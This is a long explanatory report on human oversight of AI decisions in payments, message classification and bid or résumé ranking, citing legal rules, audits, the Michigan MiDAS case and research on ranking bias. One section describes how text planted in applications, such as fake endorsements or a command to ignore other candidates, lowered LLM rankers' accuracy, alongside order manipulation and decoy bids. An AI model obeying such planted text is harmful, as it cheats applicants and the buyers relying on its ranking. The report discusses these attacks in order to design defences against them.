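Separation of duties comes mainly from the COSO framework, the standard that most US listed companies use to assess their controls. Under the framework, management should divide incompatible duties, such as preparing and releasing a payment, among different people, or choose alternative controls where this isn't practical. The framework predates AI agents and doesn't settle whether two agents can count as separate parties. An auditor would probably ask who can change the agents' instructions, because an administrator who controls both the agent that prepares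 payments and the agent that releases them can do both jobs.

A company's own documents often set stricter requirements than the statute does. If its list of controls includes "the controller approves every payment above $10,000", removing that step disables a documented control. Management can replace the control, but it has to show that the new one works, and it must disclose in its quarterly report any changes that materially affect its financial reporting controls.

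Under the US auditing standard for internal controls, AS 2201, auditors also test whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. The audit regulator's Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 (2013) warned them that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. For example, if a clerk approves 400 payments in two minutes, the complete set of approvals is very weak evidence that anyone checked the payments.

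### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Payment law deals mainly with whether the customer authorised a payment, and much less with whether the payment was sensible, so a person who only clicks "approve" usually meets the legal requirement. That click can work against the customer, because it makes it harder to argue later that the agent acted without permission.

In the United States, a company usually bears the loss from an unauthorised business transfer. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally lets a bank treat a payment order as the company's own, even if nobody at the company authorised it, provided the bank followed in good faith a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The company can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order did not come from someone it had entrusted with payments or someone who got access through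 the company. It is unlikely to be able to prove this if its own agent sent the order using the company's login.

US consumers have more protection, but the rules fit AI agents badly. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. If a consumer gives a card to someone who then spends more than agreed, the official commentary makes the consumer fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. For credit cards, Regulation Z caps liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. Both rules were written with people in mind, and it is unclear how they apply when third-party software makes the payment.

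In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Its authentication log alone doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. A consumer could therefore argue that permission for an AI agent to book one hotel was not consent to book another, but it is uncertain whether this argument would succeed if the agent had valid credentials.

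Businesses have less protection because they can agree with their bank to waive several of these rules. If the purchasing department's system enters a wrong account number, the bank is not liable for sending the money there and only has to make reasonable efforts to recover it.

EU law also requires two-factor authentication for most electronic payments. For online payments, the approval must be tied to the amount and the recipient. A person therefore often has to approve a consumer's payment, but secure corporate payment systems can be exempt, so an accounts department can't assume that its bank will ask anyone to approve a payment file.

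The hardest cases are purchases that stay within the agent's permission but are not what the customer wanted. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman, who founded an AI company, argues that no existing rule determines whether the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company bears the loss. She suggests assigning the loss in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

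PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney went further at a banking conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The proposal is not current law. Until courts or legislators settle the matter, a business's best chance of recovering money from an AI provider is probably its contract, which it should read before giving an agent access to a bank account.

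The table shows the rules as they stand in December 2026. Where a rule does not require a specific record, the last column lists the evidence a company would need to defend its decision.

| Decision type | Rule | Required human role | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a job or loan applicant in the EU | GDPR Article 22, in force | A person with real influence before the decision, or an exception with its safeguards, usually human review on request | What the reviewer saw, decided and changed |
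| Rank job applicants or score borrowers in the EU | AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 | Trained overseers who can override and stop the system | System logs for at least six months |
| Decide on a job, loan or home in California | Privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | A reviewer who meets the three conditions; otherwise notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Evidence of the reviewer's analysis; under separate employment rules, hiring data for four years |
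| Decide on a job, loan or home in Colorado | Senate Bill 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Meaningful review on request after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | Compliance records for three years, such as system versions and change logs |
| Pay a supplier from a US listed company | Securities Exchange Act and Sarbanes-Oxley section 404, in force | General or specific authorisation by management, with incompatible duties separated or other controls in place | The authorisation, its limits, and what any reviewer checked |
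| Let an agent make a payment | US and EU payment law, in force | The customer's authorisation, for which a click is usually enough | The agent's instructions, spending limits and each approval |
| Route ordinary business messages | Usually none of these rules | None | None prescribed |

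## When classification into fixed categories can run without approval

The laws above usually leave a company free to label ordinary business mail without approval, and the cost rule favours doing so when an average error costs a few dollars. Both conclusions depend on what the labels mean and what happens once the system assigns them. A closed classification can run without a review gate if it meets four conditions:

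- The label list is complete, and written definitions settle the common borderline cases.
- A competent person can establish the right label from the available evidence.
- Each error is cheap, and someone can correct it.
- The label triggers no consequential act by itself.

Classification into the purchasing department's eight labels is almost ready to run without approval, but the label definitions need work. Suppose a supplier writes that payment is late for the third time and asks where the money is. The message could be a payment query or a complaint, and a clerk can call the model's answer wrong only if the definitions specify which label takes priority.

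People also disagree about such cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. The three researchers labelled the texts themselves and had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, do the same. The recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and both groups disagreed among themselves on the same texts. When the researchers clarified a vague set of definitions, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

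Choosing among eight labels may be harder than answering yes or no, and agreement doesn't prove that a label is right. But the result suggests starting with a small test in which two clerks label the same 100 messages separately. The department can then rewrite the definitions of the labels they disagreed on.

### Reading the errors class by class

If people don't approve every label, the department needs another way to find errors. The department starts with a test set of messages that clerks have labelled without seeing the model's answers. A confusion matrix then compares the clerks' labels with the model's, using a row for each correct label and a column for each label the model chose. The invented example below covers a month's mail. It combines six of the eight labels and assumes that the model never confuses those six with each other.

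| Correct label | Model chose "change of supplier details" | Model chose "invoice" | Model chose one of the other six | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of supplier details | 20 | 70 | 10 | 100 |
| Invoice | 5 | 3,920 | 75 | 4,000 |
| Other six labels | 5 | 135 | 5,760 | 5,900 |

The model labels 9,700 of 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 97%. But it correctly labels only 20 of the 100 messages about changed supplier details, a recall of 20% for that class. Of the 30 messages it gives this label, 20 belong there, a precision of 67%. A model that never used the label could still reach 99% accuracy.

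The 70 messages in the invoice queue are the most worrying because the invoice process extracts a bank account number from each one. A new number could therefore reach the payment run without passing the gate for changes to bank details. The average loss of $4 per wrong label assumed in the earlier cost example would not apply to these messages.

In June 2026, Meta described the same problem in a system that labels stored data for privacy controls. One classifier labelled almost everything non-sensitive. Its overall accuracy was high, but it missed many items in a rare sensitive category. Meta therefore measures recall separately for each class.

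A random test set of 1,000 messages would contain only about ten changes of supplier details, too few to measure recall well. The department can find more by tracing last year's changes in the supplier database back to the original messages, including any that the model mislabelled. Meta also adds borderline cases and harmless examples that look sensitive. Rare cases are overrepresented in such a set, so the department has to weight each class by its share of real mail before calculating overall accuracy.

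The model also needs a way to avoid guessing. The department already has "other" for messages that fit none of the definitions, and it could add "unsure" for those that fit several. A clerk would read messages with either label. If the model labels 2% of messages "unsure", the clerk would review 200 of them a month, which would cost $200 at the earlier figure of $1 each. A sudden rise in either label may mean suppliers have started sending something the definitions don't cover.

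### Sampling audits and the rule of three

The test set measures performance on past mail, so the department also needs to check samples of new mail regularly. Each month a clerk could draw 300 messages at random, label them without seeing the model's answers and compare the two sets of labels. At ten seconds per message, this takes 50 minutes, while approving every label would take about 28 hours.

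Suppose the clerk finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

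*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, 300 checks with no errors give an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. If the clerk finds one error, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes a random sample and a checker who recognises errors. The first 300 messages of the month are not a random sample, because a supplier might introduce a new invoice layout on the 20th. The bound also applies only to the overall error rate across all the mail. Only about three of the 300 messages will concern supplier details, so even an audit that finds no errors provides almost no evidence about that class. To show that the model misses no more than about 3% of these messages, the clerk would need to check 100 messages that really belong to the class and find no errors.

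The missed messages are also hard to find because they are filed under other labels. In the example, the model gave another label to 9,970 messages, of which 80 were changes of supplier details. A random sample of 300 from that group has about a 91% chance of containing at least one of the 80. Searching the invoice queue for phrases such as "new bank account" would probably find more of them for the same effort, and it doesn't rely on the model to recognise them.

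The department should decide in advance what it will do when an audit finds a serious error. It could search for similar messages and have a clerk approve each use of the affected label until the model passes a new test. When quality drops, Meta enlarges the audit sample, stops changing the classifier or passes the problem to a person.

### Changes to the prompt or model

An audit result applies only to the model and prompt that produced the labels. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, asked two models from 2024 to sort 500 questions into six categories, using 20 prompts with the same meaning. Depending on the prompt, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini did best with a formal instruction to examine the question's meaning and worst with a conversational prompt that asked what kind of answer someone would expect.

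Both of those prompts listed the six categories without defining them, which may explain part of the gap. According to *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), many earlier studies gave models no task description. Studies with fuller instructions also found large effects, though often after larger changes to the prompt. In one test in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, but replacing words with synonyms made little difference.

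Ambiguous messages are probably the most vulnerable to changes in the prompt. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey tested about a dozen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When he changed the prompt template or the order of the categories, they nearly always changed their label for the same ambiguous item. Those models are now old, and Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones can apply shared definitions about as reliably as people. Even so, the department should rerun its test set whenever it changes the prompt, the model version or the label list. Getting the same labels on repeated runs is not enough, because a model can be consistently wrong, as Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) note in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*.

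These changes can also distort reports based on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines how the choice of model and prompt can change the conclusions researchers draw from the same texts. A manager who sees complaints double between June and July should check whether anyone changed the prompt before blaming the suppliers.

### How Meta limits the model's role

Meta avoids much of this instability by keeping the model out of most decisions. Its system labels data, and other software uses the labels to determine how long to keep the data and who may use it. A field called "age", for example, may contain a person's age or the time before a temporary copy of some data expires. The model mislabelled one such field. Changing the prompt didn't reliably fix the error, but giving the model the code that defined the field did.

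When the model handles a type of case reliably, Meta turns the pattern into a fixed rule. It tests each proposed rule against labels that people have reviewed, and then in a shadow run, where the rule processes live data without affecting any decision. A person must approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data. Fixed rules now settle about 85% of requests, and the model handles the rest, using roughly 400 times as much computing per request.

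In one round of changes, the classifier's score rose when Meta measured it against the same model's earlier labels, but a comparison with the human-reviewed labels showed that the classifier had drifted from the company's policy. Meta's account includes no error rates, so it is better evidence for the design than for the system's performance.

Meta also has people review some individual labels, for example when a case may belong to a rare sensitive category or when the label changes after the system removes one weak piece of evidence. These labels don't meet the fourth condition, because a field wrongly marked non-sensitive can lose protection without anyone making a further decision.

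### When a label is a decision in disguise

The department can check whether a label is effectively a decision by following it until it affects someone and seeing whether a person decides anything along the way. If the software discards every invoice labelled "duplicate", the label determines that those invoices won't be paid. Similarly, complaints labelled "non-urgent" go unanswered if nobody reads that queue.

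A category's wording can also be a warning sign. A clerk can check "Invoice amount does not match order" by comparing the two documents, but those documents usually can't establish "Supplier attempted fraud", which is a conclusion about someone's intentions.

Michigan's unemployment agency automated a conclusion of this kind. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud among people who had received benefits. The system followed fixed decision rules and did not use a language model. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), described the process:

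1. MiDAS found a discrepancy, such as a mismatch between wages and benefit claims, and sent the person a questionnaire.
2. If the person did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
3. The system demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
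4. If the person did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

MiDAS could not determine intent, so it treated a failure to respond as proof of intent. Many people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline because the agency made errors in notifying them.

Even a timely protest did not always stop collection. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounted that the agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It declared its findings void that September and later returned the money.

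### Error rates with and without an investigator

The state's final review identified 49,910 people with fraud cases from this period, some with more than one case, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases in which the person had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

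| Who handled the original case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate that news reports often give comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). In most of the reversed cases behind the 85% figure, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

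The table shows that having a person involved was not enough to prevent errors. According to the district court, staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the computer, so a person who followed those rules would also treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The table doesn't show that investigators prevented 41 percentage points of error, because the cases they received may have differed from the rest.

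Staff and the computer also used the same flawed method to calculate wages. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* gave interim results for cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged wages over the quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging would make it look as if they earned about $460 every week, including the weeks without work. An investigator who relied on that average would repeat the computer's mistake.

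A small audit could have exposed the problem early. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, three random cases had a 99.7% chance of including at least one wrong finding. The auditor would have had to investigate each case afresh, without using the system's rules. Automatic findings continued for almost two years. The agency's director had them switched off after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 ruling in the *Cahoo* case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

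### Separating the label from the authority to act

In October 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* told states that agency staff must make fraud determinations because these require judgements about credibility and intent. Michigan then amended the *Michigan Employment Security Act*, which now prohibits the agency from finding intentional fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must examine the facts and decide independently whether the violation was intentional.

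It matters that the review is independent. Before MiDAS launched, a consulting firm advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval only when disagreeing with the computer, which would have made it easier to accept the computer's answer.

A better design limits the label to what the system can establish. MiDAS could have used the label "wages and claim do not match", which a person can check against the records. An investigator would then have contacted the claimant and decided whether the discrepancy was fraud. The agency could have imposed a penalty only after that decision, and the case would have stayed open if the claimant had not replied.

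Software can enforce the same separation. In Vercel's developer lesson *Classify, Then Authorize*, a model labels requests for changes to a software product, and fixed code then determines what can happen next with each request. Changes to parts that other companies' software relies on always need approval, whatever the model's confidence level.

Vercel's routing code doesn't correct wrong labels, so if the model labels a risky change as a low-risk documentation fix, the code won't send it for approval. The course therefore adds separate checks later, before the system can alter the product's code.

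The purchasing department needs the same protection wherever a label could lead to a payment. The label "change of supplier details" should only open a task for a clerk. The supplier database should accept a new account number only after approval, whatever the message's label. Payments should go to the account in that database, never to one the model read from an invoice. The 70 mislabelled messages could then delay a change of account but not redirect a payment.

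## Reviewing AI-generated rankings

A review gate for an AI-generated ranking has to include items below the cutoff, because users won't see mistakes there. If a purchasing department's AI system ranks the best of 40 bids 20th and the buyer opens only the first five, the buyer never learns how good that bid was. A misrouted message is easier to catch, because a clerk sees it in the wrong queue and moves it.

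### Why a ranking is harder to check than a label

A reviewer has to read other bids to tell whether a bid belongs in fourth place, whereas a clerk can tell whether a message is an invoice from the message alone. When a language model ranks the bids, even a weak bid can change how the model orders two stronger ones.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for six jobs. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had the reverse. Adding a third candidate with two and five years, who had less experience than the first in both areas but more than the second in patient care, raised the first candidate's chances, though it should not have affected the choice between the first two. The effect appeared in all six jobs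 with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4, after averaging over every order of the candidates.

Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name. A supplier could do the same through a sister company. Both models are old, but a department can test its own system by deleting a few of the lowest-ranked bids and ranking the rest again. If the top five change, the system has this weakness.

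Someone also has to weigh the criteria against each other. Say bid A scores 9 out of 10 on price and 5 on delivery, while bid B scores 6 and 9. If price counts for 60% and delivery for 40%, A wins by 7.4 to 7.2. With equal weights, B wins by 7.5 to 7.0. If the instructions don't give weights, the model still has to trade price against delivery, and the buyer won't know how it did that.

Models can make opposite choices on such a trade-off. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models ten pairs of homeless households and asked which household in each pair should get longer-term housing. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. Either rule can be defended, but services in St. Louis, where the data came from,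 put the most vulnerable households first, so those seven models would have gone against local policy.

For many rankings, the correct order doesn't exist or becomes known too late. After a year, the department knows whether the supplier it chose delivers on time, but it never finds out how the other 39 would have done. In St. Louis, the official vulnerability score was a poor predictor of caseworkers' decisions. Among single adults, a household that received intensive help had a higher score than one that didn't in about 69% of comparisons. Among families and young people, the figure was 51% to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The supply of suitable housing explains some of this, but a reviewer still has no correct ranking to check against.

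People can also get used to not checking what falls below a ranking's cutoff. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States in late 2025. Most felt that they controlled their hiring decisions. One used an AI filter for the first screening and saw no need to double-check the candidates it removed, because she trusted it.

### How input order changes a ranking

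The 40 bids have no natural order, but the model reads them as one text, so some bid has to come first. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) measured how much the input order affects a model's rankings. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to rank 25 films for a user based on the user's viewing history. They then took a film the user did not go on to rate, placed it in each of the 25 input positions, and recorded where the model ranked it each time.

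The film's average rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst positions in the input list. In a second version of the model, trained on the same data but designed to ignore list order, the difference was 0.06 places. Three places are enough to lift a bid from seventh to fourth, above the department's cut line.

Anyone who controls the input order can exploit this. Zhang and colleagues tried 50 random orders for each of 300 films and kept the one that ranked the film highest. For 12% of the films, the average rank was outside the top five, but at least one order put the film in the top five. The order-invariant version had no such cases. With other models and with data on books and clothing, the share reached 57%, and larger models were not consistently safer. An employee who reruns a ranking until a favourite supplier appears on the shortlist is carrying out the same attack,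 perhaps without realising it.

A shuffle test measures the problem without an attacker by giving the model the same items in many random orders and comparing the results. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports this test on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with 20 orders per list. Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, is 1 if two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. For lists of 25 films or books, tau averaged between 0.58 and 0.70, which means that two rankings of the same list disagreed on about 15% to 21% of pairs on average. The models always gave the same scores for the same input, so only the order can explain the differences.

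A method can make rankings more useful without making them more stable. Bito and colleagues also tried three methods of correcting for position. One put a relevant item in the top five most often, for every model and both datasets, but its rankings barely resembled each other when the order of the items changed (tau below 0.13). Combining three shuffled runs into one ranking raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80.

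It is also hard to predict which position in the input helps an item. In Zhang and colleagues' trained model, films did best a little before the middle and worse at either end. In Bito and colleagues' tests of a version of the same model without that training, items near the start reached the top five less often than later ones. A buyer therefore can't correct the ranking with a simple rule such as distrusting whichever bid came first.

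These were small models ranking films and shopping items, and the effect may be weaker in large models with short lists. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models with five options at a time. Moving a weaker option to the first or last place changed their accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. A list of 40 bids is much longer, so the department needs to run the test on its own bids and model. It should also check how its software orders bids now. If the order is alphabetical or by time of arrival, the same suppliers may gain or lose in every tender.

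### Preference for AI-written text

Job applicants often write their résumés with the same kind of model that employers use to rank them, and suppliers can do the same with bids. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write new opening summaries for 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Each model then compared its own summaries with the human ones and picked the stronger of each pair.

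For the five larger models, the gap in favour of the model's own text was 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjustments for length, tone and other features of the writing. The gap is the probability that a model picks its own text minus the probability that it picks an equally good human one. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time.

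Such adjustments can miss real differences in quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models in this comparison still favoured their own summaries, even where people thought the human version was better. The researchers then simulated a shortlist in which the model chose four of ten résumés from five applicants, each appearing once with a human summary and once with the model's. Depending on the occupation, the versions with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list.

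The models didn't always prefer their own text to other models' text. GPT-4o, for example, chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. The models disadvantaged people who write without AI much more consistently.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models favour their own text partly because they can recognise it. They cite earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own writing usually preferred it more strongly. All the models in the résumé experiment are from the GPT-4o generation, so the department would have to test its current model. It could have the model reword a few bids written by people, without changing the facts, and see whether those bids move up the ranking.

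When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, the gap only fell from 82 points to 61. Letting two much smaller models vote alongside it reduced the gap to 30, but the weaker models can outvote GPT-4o, which may make the judgments of content worse. Because much of a bid consists of facts, the department could instead have the model copy each bid's price, delivery time and certificates into a table, then use ordinary software to rank the bids by fixed weights. A buyer could check each entry against the bid, and the supplier's prose would no longer affect those criteria.

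### Text written to influence the ranker

A bid can also contain text meant only to raise its ranking. In their recruitment test, Tang, Zhang and colleagues used groups of five applicants. In each group, one applicant met all three job criteria (education, experience and skills), and the others met two. They then gave one of the weaker applicants a fake endorsement, such as a recommendation from a chief executive. The models' accuracy in picking the best applicant fell by between 5.5 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 42 points (Gemini 3 Pro).

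A direct command to ignore all other candidates lowered the accuracy of three of the four models by 20.5 to 39 points. Claims that an applicant already had a competing offer did not lower accuracy. The exact figures are uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before tampering ranged from 56.5% to 91% across the recruitment tests, but the fake endorsements lowered accuracy in all four models.

When the other applicants met only one of the three criteria, the researchers' additions had almost no effect on GPT-4o, which picked the best applicant at least 98% of the time. Tampering is therefore most likely to work among closely matched bids, which are often the ones near the cutoff. A warning in the prompt also reduced GPT-4o's loss due to fake endorsements from 8.5 points to 2.

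### Two rankings of the same households

Some systems give a different ranking each time, even without tampering. Pokharel and colleagues had two small models rank real households by vulnerability, using the questionnaires that homeless services in St. Louis give to people seeking help. The records covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. A model can't reliably order hundreds of households at once, so the researchers had it compare about 40% of all possible pairs and combined the results into one list. They then repeated the process with the same model and data.

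The rank correlation between the two lists ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. In the worst case, when DeepSeek's model ranked young people, the two lists were almost unrelated. The correlation with the official scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

The researchers also identified the five answers that most influenced each list. These mostly differed from one run to the next, and they included questions that people had left blank. A caseworker who asked why a household ranked so low would have got a different explanation for each run.

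Each run probably compared a different random selection of pairs, which would explain some of the disagreement. Larger models might do better, but the researchers used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters because they had to keep the confidential records on their own computers, a restriction that many public services share.

### A review procedure

No single check would find all of these faults, so the purchasing department needs several:

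1. Before opening the bids, the buyer writes down the minimum requirements, the criteria and their weights.
2. The system ranks the bids 20 times, each time in a new random order, and counts how often each bid reaches the top five.
3. The buyer reads the bids that always make the list and those that sometimes do.
4. The buyer also reads a random sample of the bids that never make it.
5. Every few months, a second buyer ranks a small set of bids without seeing the system's order.

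In the first step, the buyer should write the criteria without the model's help. Some recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues had AI write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, made few changes, and then judged candidates by them. A buyer who did this would be comparing the model's ranking with criteria the model had largely written.

The buyer should also read the bids themselves, not AI summaries of them. One recruiter put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. If a summary leaves out a supplier's safety certificate, a buyer who relies on it will miss the certificate too.

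### Forty bids in twenty orders

Twenty runs that each shortlist five bids fill 100 places in total. In this invented result, three bids are shortlisted in every run and fill 60 of those places, six bids share the other 40, and 31 bids are never shortlisted.

| Bid | Runs in the top five |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 each |
| D | 14 |
| E | 9 |
| F | 7 |
| G | 5 |
| H | 3 |
| I | 2 |
| The other 31 | 0 |

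In every run, two of the six bids from D to I get through. So if a department ranks its bids only once, the input order helps decide the last two places.

The buyer should read all six bids against the written criteria and choose two for those places, rather than automatically choosing D and E because they appear most often. The counts show how the model's output changes with the order of the bids, and a bid that appears more often may still be the worse one. Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate. Bid E's nine appearances are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 66%.

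Shuffling changes only the order of the input, so the other 34 bids may still be ranked wrongly even though they look settled. Any mistake that doesn't depend on the order will appear in all 20 runs. If the model reads a price of €4,800 as €48,000, that bid will probably rank near the bottom every time. A good bid written in a supplier's own plain words could also lose every time to smoother AI-written ones, and a second model might well make the same mistake.

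Zhang and colleagues' experiment includes an example of stable error. They had one model score each film separately, so input order could not affect the scores. Even so, 15.7% of the films they tracked, none of which the user went on to rate, ranked in the top five.

The buyer will read bids A, B and C anyway, so the bids that still need checking are the 31 the model left off the list. If the model has wrongly dropped three of them and the buyer reads five of the 31 at random, there is a 42% chance of finding at least one of the three. If the model has wrongly dropped only one, the chance of finding it is 16%.

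That is weak protection for any single tender, but the chance of catching a wrongly dropped bid grows over many tenders. If the system wrongly drops one bid in each of 12 tenders, the samples have an 88% chance of including at least one of those bids. The buyer can then look for the cause and check which other bids it affected. The sample also covers bids left out by chance, since a bid that misses the list in all 20 runs could still have up to a 14% chance of making it in another order.

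Reviewing only a sample of rejections protects job applicants much less. The 26 rejections that nobody read may still count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR, and after the SCHUFA ruling the ranking itself may count as the decision.

Reading the nine contenders and five rejected bids at 20 minutes each takes 4 hours and 40 minutes, or $168 at $36 an hour. In the earlier cost example, a shortlist review cost $120 and was assumed to catch 30% of errors. The expected loss without review was $1,500 per shortlist, so the extra $48 is recovered if the catch rate rises by just over three percentage points.

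Reading all 40 bids would cost $480. The additional $312 would have to raise the catch rate by another 21 points, which is possible when so many of the errors are in bids that nobody would otherwise open. With a list this short and a valuable contract, the buyer may do best to read every bid and use the ranking only to decide where to start. Reading all of 4,000 job applications would rarely be practical, so the case for sampling is stronger there.

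For the blind ranking, the second buyer could rank eight bids taken from different parts of the list and shown in random order. Eight bids form 28 pairs. If the buyer and the system order 21 of them the same way, the agreement is 75%, but this figure means little until another buyer has ranked the same eight. If the two buyers also agree on about 21 pairs, the system agrees with a buyer about as often as another buyer does. If they agree on 26, the system is probably missing something that both buyers see. Each buyer has to finish ranking before looking at the system's list, because otherwise automation bias could produce the agreement.

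### What review changed at Jobindex

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 candidates for a typical job. Since 2023, a recommendation system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. Kaya works for Jobindex.

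The measure of gender parity was the selection rate for women divided by the selection rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio of 0.7 means that if 10 in every 1,000 men in the database were selected, 7 in every 1,000 women were.

| How the candidates were chosen | Jobs | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (its top picks) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiter's choices from the AI list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
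| Recruiter's own search, without the AI list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| AI list and recruiter's own search together | 37,070 | 0.854 |

Comparing choices within the same jobs gives the best evidence that review helped. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters used the list, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, while the candidates recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791. The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.650 among the candidates they saw on the list to 0.743 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 among those they contacted. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, so they seem unlikely to have deliberately corrected for gender, though they may have guessed it from other details.

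The comparison between using the list and skipping it is less reliable. Recruiters made that choice job by job, partly according to the industry and how difficult the job looked, so the ratios of 0.854 and 0.813 come from different kinds of jobs. The AI's own ratio was slightly higher where recruiters used the list (0.710) than across all jobs (0.699), which suggests that the jobs differed before any recruiter acted. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced fairer lists than either did alone, but only a trial that assigned jobs at random could confirm this.

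A higher ratio also doesn't prove that the choices were better. The ratio compares all the women and men in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. The only available sign of quality, the share of candidates who replied positively, hardly varied with the ratio.

After looking at the AI list, the recruiters searched the database themselves, and the candidates they contacted from those searches had the highest ratio, 0.876. This is a reason to let the purchasing department's buyer bring back any of the 35 dropped bids, instead of only approving or rejecting the five shown.

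### Why people followed a biased AI in another experiment

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found much less resistance to AI. Without AI recommendations, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

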